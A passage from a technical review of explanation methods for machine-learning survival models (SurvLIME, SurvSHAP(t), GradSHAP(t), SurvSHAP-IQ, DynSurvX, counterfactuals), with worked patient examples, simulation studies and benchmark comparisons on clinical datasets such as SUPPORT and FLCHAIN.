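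Patients in the same group have similar prognoses but may have little else in common. The diabetes and heart failure cohort has only three distinct survival curves, for patients with neither condition, one or both. The middle group, which is half the cohort, therefore mixes patients who have only diabetes with patients who have only heart failure, and a ward that planned care around it would be treating two different diseases. For a patient with diabetes alone, having diabetes contributes 0.25 to the probability of being in this group, and not having heart failure contributes another 0.25. For a patient with heart failure alone, not having diabetes raises the probability instead.

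The second model, a random forest, causes an extra problem when covariates are correlated. It considers only some of the covariates at each split, so when diabetes is not among them, it may split on the glucose meter instead. The meter can then receive credit even if the survival model never used it. Langbein and colleagues also point out that Alabdallah and colleagues did not test how much the results depend on the clustering method or the classifier, and argue that a simpler importance measure could explain the groups about as well.

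### SurvLIME fits a Cox model around one patient

LIME, a widely used explanation method, fits a simple linear model to a complex model's predictions near one case. Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020), in *SurvLIME*, fit a Cox model instead, so that the explanation can cover a whole curve. Its steps are:

1. Estimate a baseline cumulative hazard H₀(t) from the training patients.
2. Generate many artificial patients close to the patient of interest. In their experiments, Kovalev and colleagues drew 1,000 points within a distance of 0.5.
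3. Get the model's cumulative hazard for each artificial patient.
4. Give closer patients more weight. The weight is w = 1 − √(distance / 0.5).
5. Find the coefficients b that minimise the weighted squared gap between the two models' log cumulative hazards:

Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼ² × (log H(tⱼ | xₖ) − log H₀(tⱼ) − b·xₖ)² × (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ)

Here k indexes the artificial patients, j indexes the event times, and b·xₖ is the Cox model's weighted sum of covariates. The factor v = H / log H is meant to correct for comparing the logarithms of the cumulative hazards instead of the cumulative hazards.

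SurvLIME explains the cumulative hazard and returns one Cox coefficient per covariate. Because these coefficients are constant over time, they cannot show an effect that reverses. To rank covariates for a patient, analysts usually multiply each coefficient by the patient's value for that covariate.

The formula has no intercept, so the fitted coefficients depend on where each covariate has its zero. Suppose a model's log-hazard rises by 0.05 per year of age, and H₀ roughly describes a patient of the average age, 60. For a 70-year-old, the log cumulative hazard is 0.5 above the baseline. If the analyst enters age in years, the fitted coefficient is about 0.5/70 = 0.007, a seventh of the true slope. If she enters age as years above 60, the fit gives the correct 0.05. The reference patient is therefore one whose covariates are all zero, which makes sense only after centering.

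Another problem is that the factor v becomes infinite when the cumulative hazard H is 1 (37% survival), because log H is then zero. Near that point, at 41% survival, v² is 73, compared with 0.52 at 61% survival. The fit may therefore depend mostly on the short period when the patient's predicted survival passes through about 37%, for no clinical reason. Software needs a safeguard against this.

Each artificial patient's covariates vary independently, so some of these patients are implausible when covariates are correlated, although the small radius keeps them close to the patient being explained. A forest's predictions change in steps, so they may be constant within a small radius, leaving nothing to explain. A yes-or-no covariate can take values such as 0.7, and a distance of 0.5 means something different for sodium than for creatinine unless the analyst rescales both. Langbein and colleagues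 criticise the lack of justification for the radius and weights, on which the explanation can depend heavily.

Several variants change the surrogate, the simple model that stands in for the complex one. *SurvBeX* (2023) uses the Beran estimator, which builds a survival curve from similar patients, because hazards may not be proportional even in a small neighbourhood. SurvNAM uses an additive neural model, which an analyst can fit to the whole training set to explain the complex model at the population level. Langbein and colleagues object that if an additive model can match the complex one closely, the hospital might as well use the additive model for predictions.

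### Shapley values and SurvSHAP(t)

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in a 1953 game theory paper on sharing a payoff among players. To explain a patient's prediction, the calculation starts from the cohort's average prediction and reveals the patient's covariates one at a time. Each covariate is credited with the change in the prediction when it is revealed, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. This is equivalent to the earlier definition, a main effect plus an equal share of each interaction.

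Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, do this at every time point:

φⱼ(t) = average over orders of [e(t, A and j) − e(t, A)]

Here A is the set of covariates revealed before j, and e(t, A) is the average predicted survival at time t with the covariates in A fixed at the patient's values. The contributions add up exactly:

S(t | x) = average S(t) + φ₁(t) + … + φₚ(t)

The output is the patient's survival curve and the reference is the average predicted curve.

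Frank belongs to the same cohort and has diabetes but no heart failure. His hazard is 0.2 a year. Average survival at one year is 0.8032. It is 0.7445 if only his diabetes is known, 0.8618 if only the absence of heart failure is known, and 0.8187, his own prediction, if both are known. Revealing diabetes first changes the prediction by −0.0586, and revealing it second changes it by −0.0431. Diabetes contributes the average of these two changes, −0.051. The same steps give the absence of heart failure a contribution of +0.066. Apart from rounding, the two contributions add up to the 0.016 by which Frank's survival exceeds the average.

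| Years | Average survival | Diabetes | No heart failure | Frank's survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | −0.051 | +0.066 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.369 | −0.119 | +0.117 | 0.368 |
| 10 | 0.164 | −0.102 | +0.073 | 0.135 |

(Rows may differ by 0.001 because of rounding.)

Frank's curve is above the average for about 4.8 years and below it afterwards, although his risk does not change. Low-risk patients account for most of the average survival in later years, so his own survival falls below it. A doctor who saw his total turn negative in year five might wrongly conclude that his condition was getting worse.

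Ten covariates can be revealed in 3,628,800 orders, but they form only 1,024 sets of revealed covariates. An exact calculation with 100 reference patients therefore needs about 100,000 predictions to explain one person. Each prediction is a whole curve, so the same predictions cover every time point. For models with more covariates, Krzyziński and colleagues either sample the orders or fit a weighted regression to a selection of sets, but they still list computing time as a limitation.

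These methods rank covariates by adding up the absolute size of each contribution over time. This hides whether a covariate raises or lowers the prediction, and the ranking can depend on the length of follow-up.

The formula in *SurvSHAP(t)* defines e(t, A) as a conditional average, but software can also use the marginal reference, so users need to know which one theirs uses. When covariates are correlated, the marginal version relies on predictions for implausible patients, while the conditional version can give credit to a covariate the model ignores, such as the glucose meter.

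Krzyziński and colleagues applied the method to 299 heart failure patients in Pakistan. For one patient, the contribution of ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, became more negative over time. The explanations of a Cox model and a survival forest also differed for one patient, for example about platelets. The researchers suggest that a physician could use such differences to decide which prediction is more adequate. This would be hard to do, because the charts show where the models differ but not which is right.

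*Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) explains models that predict a single survival time, using the median as its reference instead of the mean. Suppose five patients have predicted times of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 years. Compared with the mean of 10, the patient with 4 years seems to do badly, although only one patient is expected to live longer. The median of 3 gives a fairer impression. According to Langbein and colleagues, however, the contributions no longer add up to the prediction, and few survival models in practice predict only a time.

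### GradSHAP(t) uses gradients between patients

Neural networks allow a faster calculation because software can compute their gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input changes. In their 2025 paper on gradients, Langbein and colleagues introduce GradSHAP(t):

1. Draw a reference patient at random from the data.
2. Pick a random point on the straight line between the reference patient and the patient to explain.
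3. Compute the gradient of the output at time t for every covariate at that point.
4. Multiply each gradient by the difference between the two patients' values for that covariate.
5. Repeat with new reference patients and points, and average.

Apart from sampling error, the contributions add up to the model's output for the patient minus its average output for the reference patients. The output can be the survival probability, the hazard or the cumulative hazard.

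Suppose the network has learned the formula behind the cohort's hazards and treats each condition as a number from 0 to 1. If the reference patient has neither condition, only diabetes differs, and it contributes −0.086 to Frank's one-year survival. If the reference patient has both, only heart failure differs, and its absence contributes +0.148. If the reference patient has the same conditions as Frank, both contributions are zero. If the reference patient has heart failure alone, both conditions differ, and diabetes contributes −0.1135 while the absence of heart failure contributes +0.1135. Averaging over the four equally common cases gives −0.050 for diabetes and +0.065 for the absence of heart failure, while SurvSHAP(t) gives −0.051 and +0.066.

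The small difference comes from the last case. SurvSHAP(t) evaluates the network on patients who have both conditions or neither, whereas GradSHAP(t)'s straight line passes through someone with half of each. No such person exists, so the network has no training data there. When two covariates are linearly related, every point between two real patients satisfies the same relationship, so GradSHAP(t) can avoid some of the impossible combinations that SurvSHAP(t) uses. Even then, the credit for each covariate remains uncertain, because coma models A, B and C give the same predictions everywhere on such a line but have different gradients for the eye and speech scores.

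One gradient calculation covers all covariates at once, so the amount of computation does not grow with the number of possible covariate sets, though it does grow with the number of time points and sampled reference patients. The method does not work on forests, whose step-shaped predictions have no useful gradients. Langbein and colleagues report that it balances speed and accuracy better than SurvSHAP(t) or SurvLIME.

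Simpler gradient methods can also be adapted to survival curves. Multiplying each gradient by the covariate's value implicitly compares the patient with a reference patient whose covariates are all zero, which makes no sense for a laboratory value such as sodium. Integrated gradients use one chosen reference, often the average patient, but an average of very different patients may resemble none of them. Averaging the results over real reference patients avoids having to choose one.

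### SurvSHAP-IQ adds pairs

Frank's contributions of −0.051 and +0.066 do not show that diabetes and heart failure interact on the survival scale. SurvSHAP-IQ, the estimator that Langbein and colleagues built on SurvFD, reports each pair separately:

S(t | x) = average S(t) + Σ φⱼ(t) + Σ φⱼₖ(t)

With two covariates, the pair's contribution is their interaction in the functional decomposition. For Frank at one year, that is 0.8187 − 0.7445 − 0.8618 + 0.8032 = 0.0156. The individual contributions become −0.0586 and +0.0586, which cancel. Frank's whole advantage over the average at one year therefore comes from the interaction, which SurvSHAP(t) had divided between his two covariates.

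With more covariates, the method repeats this calculation for every set of the remaining ones and takes a weighted average. It can handle larger groups, but stopping at pairs spreads any three-way interaction over the pairs and single covariates. Like SurvSHAP(t), it explains a predicted curve relative to the average curve. Langbein and colleagues use the marginal reference, so when covariates are correlated, the method again evaluates the model on implausible patients.

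In a model of survival with uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye, a small tumour diameter and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival. Their interaction was negative, so having both raised it by less than the sum of their separate effects. Langbein and colleagues interpret this as redundancy in the model. On the survival scale, some of the interaction could also come from the shape of the survival curve, as in the theoretical examples.

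Computing time and the number of pairs a reader has to interpret limit its use. Exact calculation is feasible up to about ten covariates. The 14 covariates of SUPPORT form 16,384 sets, and each set needs an average over reference patients. For larger models, Langbein and colleagues estimate the contributions from a sample of sets. The regression method was the most accurate of those they compared, but it needs more sampled sets than there are interactions, which means more than 91 for the pairs in SUPPORT and more than 2,415 for the pairs in a model with 70 genes.

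### DynSurvX locates the measurements that matter

All the methods so far assume one value per covariate. Patients with a chronic disease have repeated blood tests, and a doctor may want to know whether last month's result or last year's drives the current prediction. Nguyen and Guilloux (2026), in *DynSurvX*, explain models that use such histories. Their method explains one number at a time, mainly the time the patient can expect to live between now and a chosen horizon. The reference is the average prediction when other patients' values replace the patient's own. The calculation has two phases:

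1. **Screening.** Treat each series of measurements as a single covariate and compute Shapley values for all covariates. Keep the series whose share of the total absolute contribution exceeds a threshold.
2. **Locating.** Treat each remaining series as one time interval and split it in half. Compute Shapley values for the intervals, split those with a large share again, and stop when no interval has a large enough share or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

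Suppose a patient has 16 bilirubin measurements. After the first split, visits 9 to 16 account for 80% of the bilirubin contribution, so the method splits them again. There are now three intervals, so the threshold for another split is at most a third. If visits 13 to 16 account for 60% and the other two intervals fall below the threshold, the method splits only visits 13 to 16 further, which gives the most detail on the visits that contribute most.

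Nguyen and Guilloux compared DynSurvX with WindowSHAP, which computes Shapley values for combinations of covariates and time windows. DynSurvX took 41 to 80% less computation on their three datasets. WindowSHAP also ran into memory limits, so they restricted the number of combinations it evaluated.

Screening can discard a series that matters. If high early values lower a patient's predicted survival and low recent values raise it by the same amount, the total is close to zero and the series never reaches the second phase. Nguyen and Guilloux varied the screening threshold on data from 312 patients with a rare liver disease, and the main patterns barely changed. This is reassuring for that dataset but does not show that the method would find effects that cancel out. The researchers recommend repeating the check on new data.

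Correlation is a particular problem here because a patient's successive measurements are usually similar. Replacing the values in one interval with another patient's can produce a history in which bilirubin is normal in February, ten times higher in March and normal again in April. Nguyen and Guilloux acknowledge that strongly dependent covariates can lead to unrealistic histories and plan to try conditional estimates.

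### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations propose a change to the patient's record. Kovalev and Utkin (2020), in *Counterfactual explanation of machine learning survival models*, judge the change by the mean time to the event, m(x), which is the area under the predicted survival curve. For a patient x, they look for an altered patient z that minimises

max(0, r − (m(z) − m(x))) + C × distance(z, x)

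The first part is zero once the predicted mean time has grown by the required amount r. The second part keeps z close to x, and C sets the balance between the two. For a Cox model, the problem has an exact solution. For other models, Kovalev and Utkin use particle swarm optimisation, which moves many candidate patients through the covariate space towards the best solutions found so far. The output is the mean time, and the reference is the patient's own record.

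Eva, who has both diabetes and heart failure, has a hazard of 0.4 and a mean survival time of 2.5 years. To reach 5 years, her hazard must fall to 0.2. Removing either condition would do this, at a distance of 1. But if the algorithm treats the conditions as numbers, it finds a closer solution, at a distance of 0.71, in which she has half of diabetes and half of heart failure. In their review, Langbein and colleagues note that the method cannot handle categorical covariates. It also does not limit how many covariates change, offer several alternatives, or check that the new patient is plausible, so when covariates are correlated it may suggest a patient who could not exist.

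They also object to the mean time because it includes the part of the curve beyond the end of follow-up, where the model has to extrapolate, and because clinicians often find the median or another percentile more useful. Alabdallah and colleagues (2024) instead build counterfactuals on groups of similar survival curves, and illustrate the method on one medical dataset and two about machine maintenance. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) finds counterfactuals for models of repeated sensor readings, also for maintenance, and describes the whole field as relatively underexplored.

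The word "counterfactual" has two meanings in this literature. In research on treatment effects, it means what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment, and estimating it requires assumptions about why patients received the treatment they did. In a counterfactual explanation, it means only what the model would predict for a different record. Kovalev and Utkin's example of the patient on one tablet mixes these meanings. It would be safer to say that the model predicts a longer time for patients whose records are the same except for a higher dose.

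Even that wording can lead to the wrong decision. In the hospital that records glucose meters but not diabetes, the smallest change that improves a meter owner's prediction is giving up the meter. Any doctor would see that mistake, but it is much harder to spot when the proxy is a blood test result that a drug could change.

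## Tests on simulated patients

Nobody knows a real patient's true hazard, so an explanation can't be checked against it. In a simulation, the researchers write the hazard formula themselves. They draw each patient's covariates at random, calculate the survival curve from the formula, pick a random number between 0 and 1, and set the event time to when the curve falls to that number. If the number is 0.3, Frank, whose hazard is a constant 0.2 a year, dies after about six years.

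If an explanation then disagrees with the formula, either the model has learned the wrong formula or the explainer has misdescribed the model. Explaining the true formula directly, without a fitted model, distinguishes these two errors. Most of the experiments below explain only fitted models.

### An effect that reverses

A common test simulates a covariate whose effect changes direction over time. Krzyziński and colleagues used it in 2022 when they introduced SurvSHAP(t). They simulated 1,000 patients, a third of them censored, with five covariates. The first protected patients until about time 2.1 and harmed them afterwards, the next three had constant effects, and the fifth had practically none. A random survival forest predicted much better than a Cox model, with an integrated Brier score of 0.097 compared with 0.167. In the patient they plotted, the first covariate's contribution turned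 from positive to negative in the forest but not in the Cox model.

To check this across the cohort, they counted the patients for whom a covariate's contribution was both positive for more than 5% of the period and negative for more than 5% of it.

| Covariate | True effect | Forest | Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protective, then harmful | 95.4% | 0% |
| 2 | Constant | 12.7% | 0% |
| 3 | Constant | 15.4% | 7.2% |
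| 4 | Constant | 27.4% | 6.6% |
| 5 | Practically none | 48.1% | 1.5% |

The measure identifies the reversing covariate, but in the forest it also flags the useless one for almost half the patients, probably because tiny contributions cross zero by chance. So with real patients, a sign change would mean little unless the contribution was also large. The Cox model's few sign changes may come from the survival scale, where the contribution of a near-average value can change from positive to negative over time, as Frank's total did.

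When Krzyziński and colleagues recomputed the contributions with 10,000 reference patients, the overall pattern barely changed, but the errors for the covariate whose effect reverses were large in both models. They suspect that such effects need more reference patients to explain accurately.

The 2025 review by Langbein and colleagues shows that a model can rank covariates correctly by importance and still have the wrong shape for the effect of the most important one. They simulated a treatment that first helps and later harms. The forest found the reversal and the Cox model missed it, but permutation importance gave the correct order in both models, with treatment first, then a covariate with a moderate effect, then one with no effect.

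To evaluate their gradient methods, Langbein and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients, trained DeepSurv, Cox-Time and DeepHit on 9,500 of them without tuning, and tested on the other 500. In the first setting, three covariates had constant log hazard ratios of 1.7, −2.4 and 0. For the two patients they examined, the gradients of all three models showed the first covariate lowering survival, the second raising it more strongly and the third having almost no effect. Cox-Time's curves resembled DeepSurv's, so Cox-Time had learned constant effects even though it can model effects that change over time.

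The second setting used this hazard:

h(t | x) = 0.15 × √t × exp((6 log t − 3) × x₁ + 1.7x₂ − 2.4x₃)

A fourth covariate had no effect. The paper's main text describes x₁ as harmful before time 2 and protective after it, but the formula and the survival curves in the appendix show the reverse. x₁, which lies between 0 and 1, lowers the hazard until time 1.65, when 6 log t reaches 3, and raises it after that. Its effect on survival reverses later, because more patients with a high x₁ are still alive at time 1.65. If x₂ and x₃ are zero, 95% of patients with x₁ = 0.75 are alive at that time, against 90% of those with x₁ = 0.25. The two survival curves cross at about 2.1, and by time 3, 15% of the first group are alive, against 53% of the second. A correct explanation should therefore show the effect of x₁ reversing at 1.65 on the hazard scale and at about 2 on the survival scale.

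| Model | C-index | Integrated Brier score | Gradients show the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox-Time | 0.850 | 0.058 | Yes |
| DeepSurv | 0.860 | 0.060 | No |
| DeepHit | 0.805 | 0.095 | Yes |

DeepSurv cannot represent the reversal because it keeps hazard ratios constant over time, yet it had the highest C-index. DeepHit showed the reversal despite having the worst scores. This is a good reason to explain a model before using it, since the accuracy scores barely reflected what DeepSurv had missed.

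Cox-Time also seemed to spread part of the changing effect to the other covariates, as the forest had in the 2022 experiment. Both teams attribute this to the models, which are not given the form of the effect and have difficulty identifying its source. That is plausible, but on the survival scale even constant effects make contributions that change over time. Neither team applied its explanation method to the true survival function, so it is unclear how much of the spread is due to model error.

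The results for one of the two example patients are easy to misinterpret. This patient had x₁ = 0.75 and x₃ = −1.15, and had the event at time 1.42. Langbein and colleagues attribute the early event to both values. By the formula, however, x₁ was still protective at 1.42 and roughly halved the hazard compared with x₁ = 0. x₃ multiplied the hazard by about 16, which is enough to explain the early event.

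### Contributions that add up can still be wrong

Many of these papers also test local accuracy, the property that contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. At each time, the test computes the gap between the sum of the contributions and this difference for every patient, then scales the root mean square of the gaps by the size of the predictions. A score of zero means the contributions add up exactly for every patient.

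In the 2022 experiment, the error of the SurvSHAP(t) explanations was about 0.0000001 for both models, although the forest had captured the reversing effect and the Cox model had missed it. This error measures only how closely an explanation matches the model's own output, so it does not show whether the model is right about the patients.

A similar pattern appears in the 2026 study of interactions. Langbein and colleagues fitted a Cox model and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, to ten simulated datasets. In six of them, the model that ranked patients worse had the smaller adding-up error. In one, for example, the Cox model had a C-index of 0.655 and an error of 0.0003, while boosting had a C-index of 0.744 and an error of 0.0135.

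A small local accuracy error also doesn't show that each covariate received the right share. At one year, diabetes contributes −0.051 to Frank's survival and the absence of heart failure contributes +0.066. If a programming mistake swapped the two numbers, the chart would show diabetes prolonging his life, but the sum and the local accuracy error would stay the same.

The test is still useful for finding faults in code and for checking approximations. When Krzyziński and colleagues applied it to SurvLIME, the error was much larger than with SurvSHAP(t), because SurvLIME replaces the forest's curve with a Cox curve that may not fit it.

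### Interactions from a formula that has none

In their 2026 study, Langbein and colleagues simulated ten datasets of 1,000 patients each, with three independent, normally distributed covariates. The log-hazard was a plain sum in the simplest dataset, and the others added curved effects, interactions, changes over time or several of these. The researchers first applied SurvSHAP-IQ to the true log-hazard, hazard and survival functions.

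The simplest dataset has a constant baseline hazard of 0.03 and a log-hazard of 0.4x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.6x₃ on top of it. For a patient with values of −1.265, 2.416 and −0.644, the explanation of the log-hazard correctly showed three constant effects and practically no interactions. On the hazard and survival scales, interactions appeared, as the theory of functional decomposition predicts. The formula for a Cox model's interactions gives their size on the hazard scale:

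| Term | Contribution to the hazard |
|---|---|
| Average hazard | 0.0536 |
| x₁ alone | −0.0238 |
| x₂ alone | −0.0480 |
| x₃ alone | +0.0123 |
| x₁ with x₂ | +0.0213 |
| x₁ with x₃ | −0.0054 |
| x₂ with x₃ | −0.0110 |
| All three | +0.0049 |
| The patient's hazard | 0.0039 |

The average and the three separate effects alone add up to −0.0059, and a hazard cannot be negative. A chart on this scale therefore needs the interactions, even though the covariates do not interact in the log-hazard. (In these experiments, the researchers limited SurvSHAP-IQ to pairs, so it spread the three-way term over the others.)

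The test on the most complex dataset confirmed that a changing interaction can make a constant effect appear to change. In this dataset, x₁ has a constant effect of its own, but its interaction with x₃ grows over time. For the same patient, the contribution of x₁ alone to the log-hazard starts at 0.24 and falls to about −0.84 by time 70.

Langbein and colleagues then repeated the experiment with correlated covariates. Correlation made little difference when the formula had no interactions, but it changed the explanation a great deal when x₁ and x₃ interacted. In one dataset, the same patient's contribution from x₁ went from −0.53 with independent covariates to +0.33 at a correlation of 0.9, and the interaction's contribution went from −0.72 to −1.59. The hazard formula stayed the same, but the method measures each effect from the cohort average, which changed because the average of the product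 x₁x₃ rises with the correlation. Two hospitals with the same model could therefore get opposite signs for the same covariate in identical patients, and both explanations would be correct by the method's definition.

The H-statistic, which measures interactions, has a related problem. In their 2025 review, Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with three covariates, of which only x₁ and x₂ interacted. For a random survival forest, the statistic rose quickly to about 1 for that pair, but it also reached almost 0.25 for x₁ and x₃. The researchers treat the second result as an error by the forest, but some of it may be a real interaction on the survival scale, the scale they used for the statistic.

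### Ranking and speed

The simulations in the original SurvLIME paper used only data from Cox models and mainly checked whether the method recovered the known coefficients. The 2025 review points out that this tests the optimisation more than the explanations. Krzyziński and colleagues reused the design to compare SurvLIME with SurvSHAP(t). They simulated two datasets of 1,000 patients with five covariates, two of which mattered, and fitted a Cox model to each. For each test patient, they ranked the covariates by the absolute value of coefficient times covariate value and measured how closely each explainer's ranking matched this one, with 1 meaning an identical order.

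| Dataset | SurvLIME | SurvSHAP(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates centred on zero | 0.763 | 0.917 |
| Covariates not centred on zero | 0.454 | 0.745 |

SurvSHAP(t)'s lead is convincing because the yardstick should favour SurvLIME, whose variables analysts rank by the same product. SurvSHAP(t) measures contributions from the average prediction, while the yardstick measures them from a patient whose values are all zero. These reference points differ in the second dataset, which may explain why SurvSHAP(t) agreed less with the yardstick there.

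The 2025 paper on gradient methods repeated the comparison and added GradSHAP(t). Langbein and colleagues gave five covariates steadily increasing effects, trained the networks on 2,000 patients and explained 300 others. GradSHAP(t) and SurvSHAP(t) produced nearly identical rankings that followed the true order, while SurvLIME placed each covariate in each position about equally often. This measure is rougher, because a correct explanation should not rank the covariates the same way for everyone. For example, the strongest covariate contributes little to the risk of a patient who has an average value of it.

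To compare speed, the same team trained the three networks on 1,000 patients with varying numbers of covariates and timed the explanations of 100 others, taking the median of 20 runs. SurvSHAP(t)'s running time rose steeply with the number of covariates. GradSHAP(t) was faster in every configuration, even with 50 sampled points on each line between patients instead of 5. In a separate test with 20 or 30 covariates (the paper gives both numbers), its adding-up error was comparable to SurvSHAP(t)'s and shrank with more sampled points. GradSHAP(t)'s main advantage in these tests is therefore speed, but the data had no interactions in the log-hazard and no strong correlations, the conditions under which the two methods are most likely to differ.

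### Repeated measurements

Nguyen and Guilloux tested DynSurvX on 1,000 simulated patients with three fixed covariates and five series of measurements, about 57 readings per series. Each patient has a hidden risk level that moves up and down, and the event happens when it reaches 12. Only two of the five series affect the risk level. In the stronger one, the latest reading has a weight of 5 and each earlier reading has a weight of 0.05 or less. The researchers converted the weights into theoretical importance scores and compared them with DynSurvX's results for 200 patients.

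How closely DynSurvX's explanations matched the theoretical scores depended on the model being explained. CoxSig, a Cox-type model that summarises the shape of each patient's measurement history, predicted best, and its explanations came closest to the theoretical scores. For Dynamic-DeepHit, a version of DeepHit for repeated measurements, DynSurvX identified the most influential series but put more weight on recent readings. For DySurv, another neural network, it spread importance more broadly. DynSurvX also came closer to the theoretical scores than two other methods. JointLIME, which fits a simpler model around one patient, missed several influential covariates, and WindowSHAP identified the main series but located their effects in time less accurately.

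Nguyen and Guilloux warn that the theoretical scores are not equivalent to attributions. The scores use the size of each weight but not the patient's readings, whereas a Shapley value depends on both, so only the broad pattern can match. Nguyen and Guilloux also acknowledge that when a model predicts poorly, either the model or DynSurvX could have caused a mismatch. Explaining the true risk process directly would have helped to settle this.

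### What simulated patients lack

In all these experiments, patients leave observation at a fixed time or at random, for reasons unrelated to their health. Only 2.6% of Nguyen and Guilloux's simulated patients were censored, compared with 57% and 51% in their two clinical datasets. Real censoring can also be informative, meaning that it is related to patients' risk. Suppose that 40 of 100 frail patients will die within a month, but 30 of those 40 move to a hospice first and drop out of the records. A model would estimate the frail patients' risk at 10 to 14%, depending on when the 30 leave. If 20% of the other patients die, all under observation, the model will treat frailty as protective, and an exact explainer will report it as protective.

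The simulated records also have no missing values. In a hospital, a missing test often means that a doctor saw no reason to order it, so the missing value itself gives information about the patient's risk. None of these experiments shows how SurvSHAP(t) or GradSHAP(t) divides credit between a blood test's result and the decision to order the test.

Simulations also leave out how doctors choose treatments. Suppose half the patients have a hazard of 0.4 a year and half 0.1, a drug halves the hazard for everyone, and doctors give it to 80% of the high-risk patients and 20% of the others. If the records omit what the doctors saw, the average hazard at the start is 0.17 among treated patients and 0.16 among untreated ones. A well-fitted model will then show the drug as slightly harmful, even though its contributions add up exactly.

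The same example leaves out a covariate that affects survival. The models for the simulated datasets, however, receive every covariate in the formula, so the tests never include the drift in hazard ratios that an unrecorded covariate causes among survivors.

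## Accuracy and stability on patient datasets

Researchers do not know the true formula behind real patients' outcomes, so they cannot check an explanation against it. They can still measure how well a model predicts outcomes for patients it has not seen, and whether refitting it on different patients gives the same explanation.

### Do readable models predict worse?

Ketenci and colleagues compared ADHAM with ten other models on SUPPORT and two more datasets. FLCHAIN records blood levels of free light chains (antibody fragments) and deaths among 6,524 people in Olmsted County, Minnesota. It has 16 covariates, a median follow-up of almost 12 years and 70% censoring. The kidney cohort contains 10,173 patients of a large urban hospital who had recently developed chronic kidney disease. Its event is a diagnosis of acute kidney injury in hospital, and it has 33 covariates, a median follow-up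 of 67 days and 64% censoring.

The researchers split each dataset into five parts and tested every model on each part in turn. Of the remaining patients, 70% served for training and 30% for choosing which version of the model to keep. The scores are averages over the five tests, at the times by which a quarter, half and three quarters of the events had happened. These are the results on SUPPORT:

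| Model | C-index at the three horizons | Brier score at the three horizons |
|---|---|---|
| ADHAM, regularised | 0.660, 0.630, 0.620 | 0.144, 0.222, 0.247 |
| ADHAM, not regularised | 0.613, 0.588, 0.588 | 0.142, 0.219, 0.237 |
| TimeNAM | 0.621, 0.612, 0.615 | 0.142, 0.215, 0.230 |
| TimeNA2M | 0.643, 0.618, 0.610 | 0.139, 0.216, 0.238 |
| Cox | 0.553, 0.567, 0.590 | 0.262, 0.222, 0.351 |
| Random survival forest | 0.662, 0.624, 0.614 | 0.139, 0.214, 0.230 |
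| DeepHit | 0.652, 0.613, 0.605 | 0.141, 0.220, 0.236 |
| Deep Hazard Analysis | 0.663, 0.631, 0.615 | 0.138, 0.211, 0.231 |
| Same probability for everyone | 0.5 | 0.141, 0.225, 0.250 |

The last row is a baseline that readers can work out themselves. About 68% of the SUPPORT patients died, so about 17% had died by the first horizon. If very few patients were censored by then, giving every patient an 83% chance of surviving to that horizon would score 0.17 × 0.83, or 0.141.

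Regularised ADHAM ranks patients about as well as the best black box, Deep Hazard Analysis. Its C-index at the first horizon is 0.003 lower, and the standard errors are 0.006 and 0.008. But its probabilities are barely better than the baseline at the later horizons and slightly worse at the first. TimeNAM ranks patients less well, but its Brier scores are within 0.003 of the forest's at every horizon. TimeNA2M comes closest to combining good ranking with accurate probabilities, at least at the first horizon.

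The Cox model's Brier scores of 0.262 and 0.351 look wrong. Even a Cox model that had learned nothing from the covariates would follow the cohort's average survival curve, so its Brier score should be about as good as the reference. The scores suggest an error in calculating the fitted model's survival probabilities, which makes them weak evidence against Cox models.

| Model | Kidney, C-index | Kidney, Brier score | FLCHAIN, C-index | FLCHAIN, Brier score |
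|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHAM, regularised | 0.620, 0.618, 0.607 | 0.090, 0.170, 0.236 | 0.798, 0.795, 0.791 | 0.064, 0.114, 0.154 |
| ADHAM, not regularised | 0.603, 0.597, 0.592 | 0.089, 0.167, 0.226 | 0.776, 0.782, 0.779 | 0.060, 0.102, 0.135 |
| TimeNAM | 0.622, 0.610, 0.597 | 0.089, 0.168, 0.217 | 0.796, 0.796, 0.791 | 0.060, 0.104, 0.134 |
| TimeNA2M | 0.625, 0.612, 0.591 | 0.099, 0.192, 0.261 | 0.802, 0.797, 0.791 | 0.065, 0.118, 0.160 |
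| Cox | 0.593, 0.582, 0.579 | 0.089, 0.168, 0.224 | 0.789, 0.794, 0.791 | 0.103, 0.098, 0.168 |
| Random survival forest | 0.628, 0.621, 0.611 | 0.088, 0.164, 0.216 | 0.801, 0.798, 0.793 | 0.059, 0.099, 0.124 |
| DeepHit | 0.642, 0.630, 0.617 | 0.088, 0.161, 0.216 | 0.794, 0.795, 0.792 | 0.061, 0.101, 0.127 |
| Deep Hazard Analysis | 0.623, 0.609, 0.606 | 0.089, 0.164, 0.217 | 0.801, 0.800, 0.795 | 0.058, 0.097, 0.122 |

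On FLCHAIN, nearly all the models rank patients equally well, and at the last horizon the plain Cox model is only 0.004 behind the best network. The Brier scores differ more. At that horizon the reference score is about 0.17, and ADHAM, at 0.154, improves on it by less than half as much as Deep Hazard Analysis, at 0.122. Interpretability alone does not explain the gap, because TimeNAM, which is interpretable, scores 0.134, while Cox-Time, a black box, scores 0.160.

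Ketenci and colleagues conclude that ADHAM performs on par with the best interpretable models. They count 27 comparisons among these models, covering three datasets, three horizons and three measures (two ranking measures and the Brier score). Regularised ADHAM comes top or joint top in nine, as many as TimeNA2M, and all nine are on ranking measures. They describe the loss of calibration from regularisation as slight, but on FLCHAIN regularisation raises the Brier score at the last horizon from 0.135 to 0.154. Any such error carries over into ADHAM's contributions, because they divide up the predicted hazard.

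The subgroups may partly explain the poor calibration. Morrill, Puli and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Experts Speak* that survival models that group similar patients often lose calibration and accuracy, because each patient's prediction has to resemble the group's. ADHAM's subgroup memberships are softer, but its hazards are still averages of shared curves.

### Comparisons beyond ADHAM

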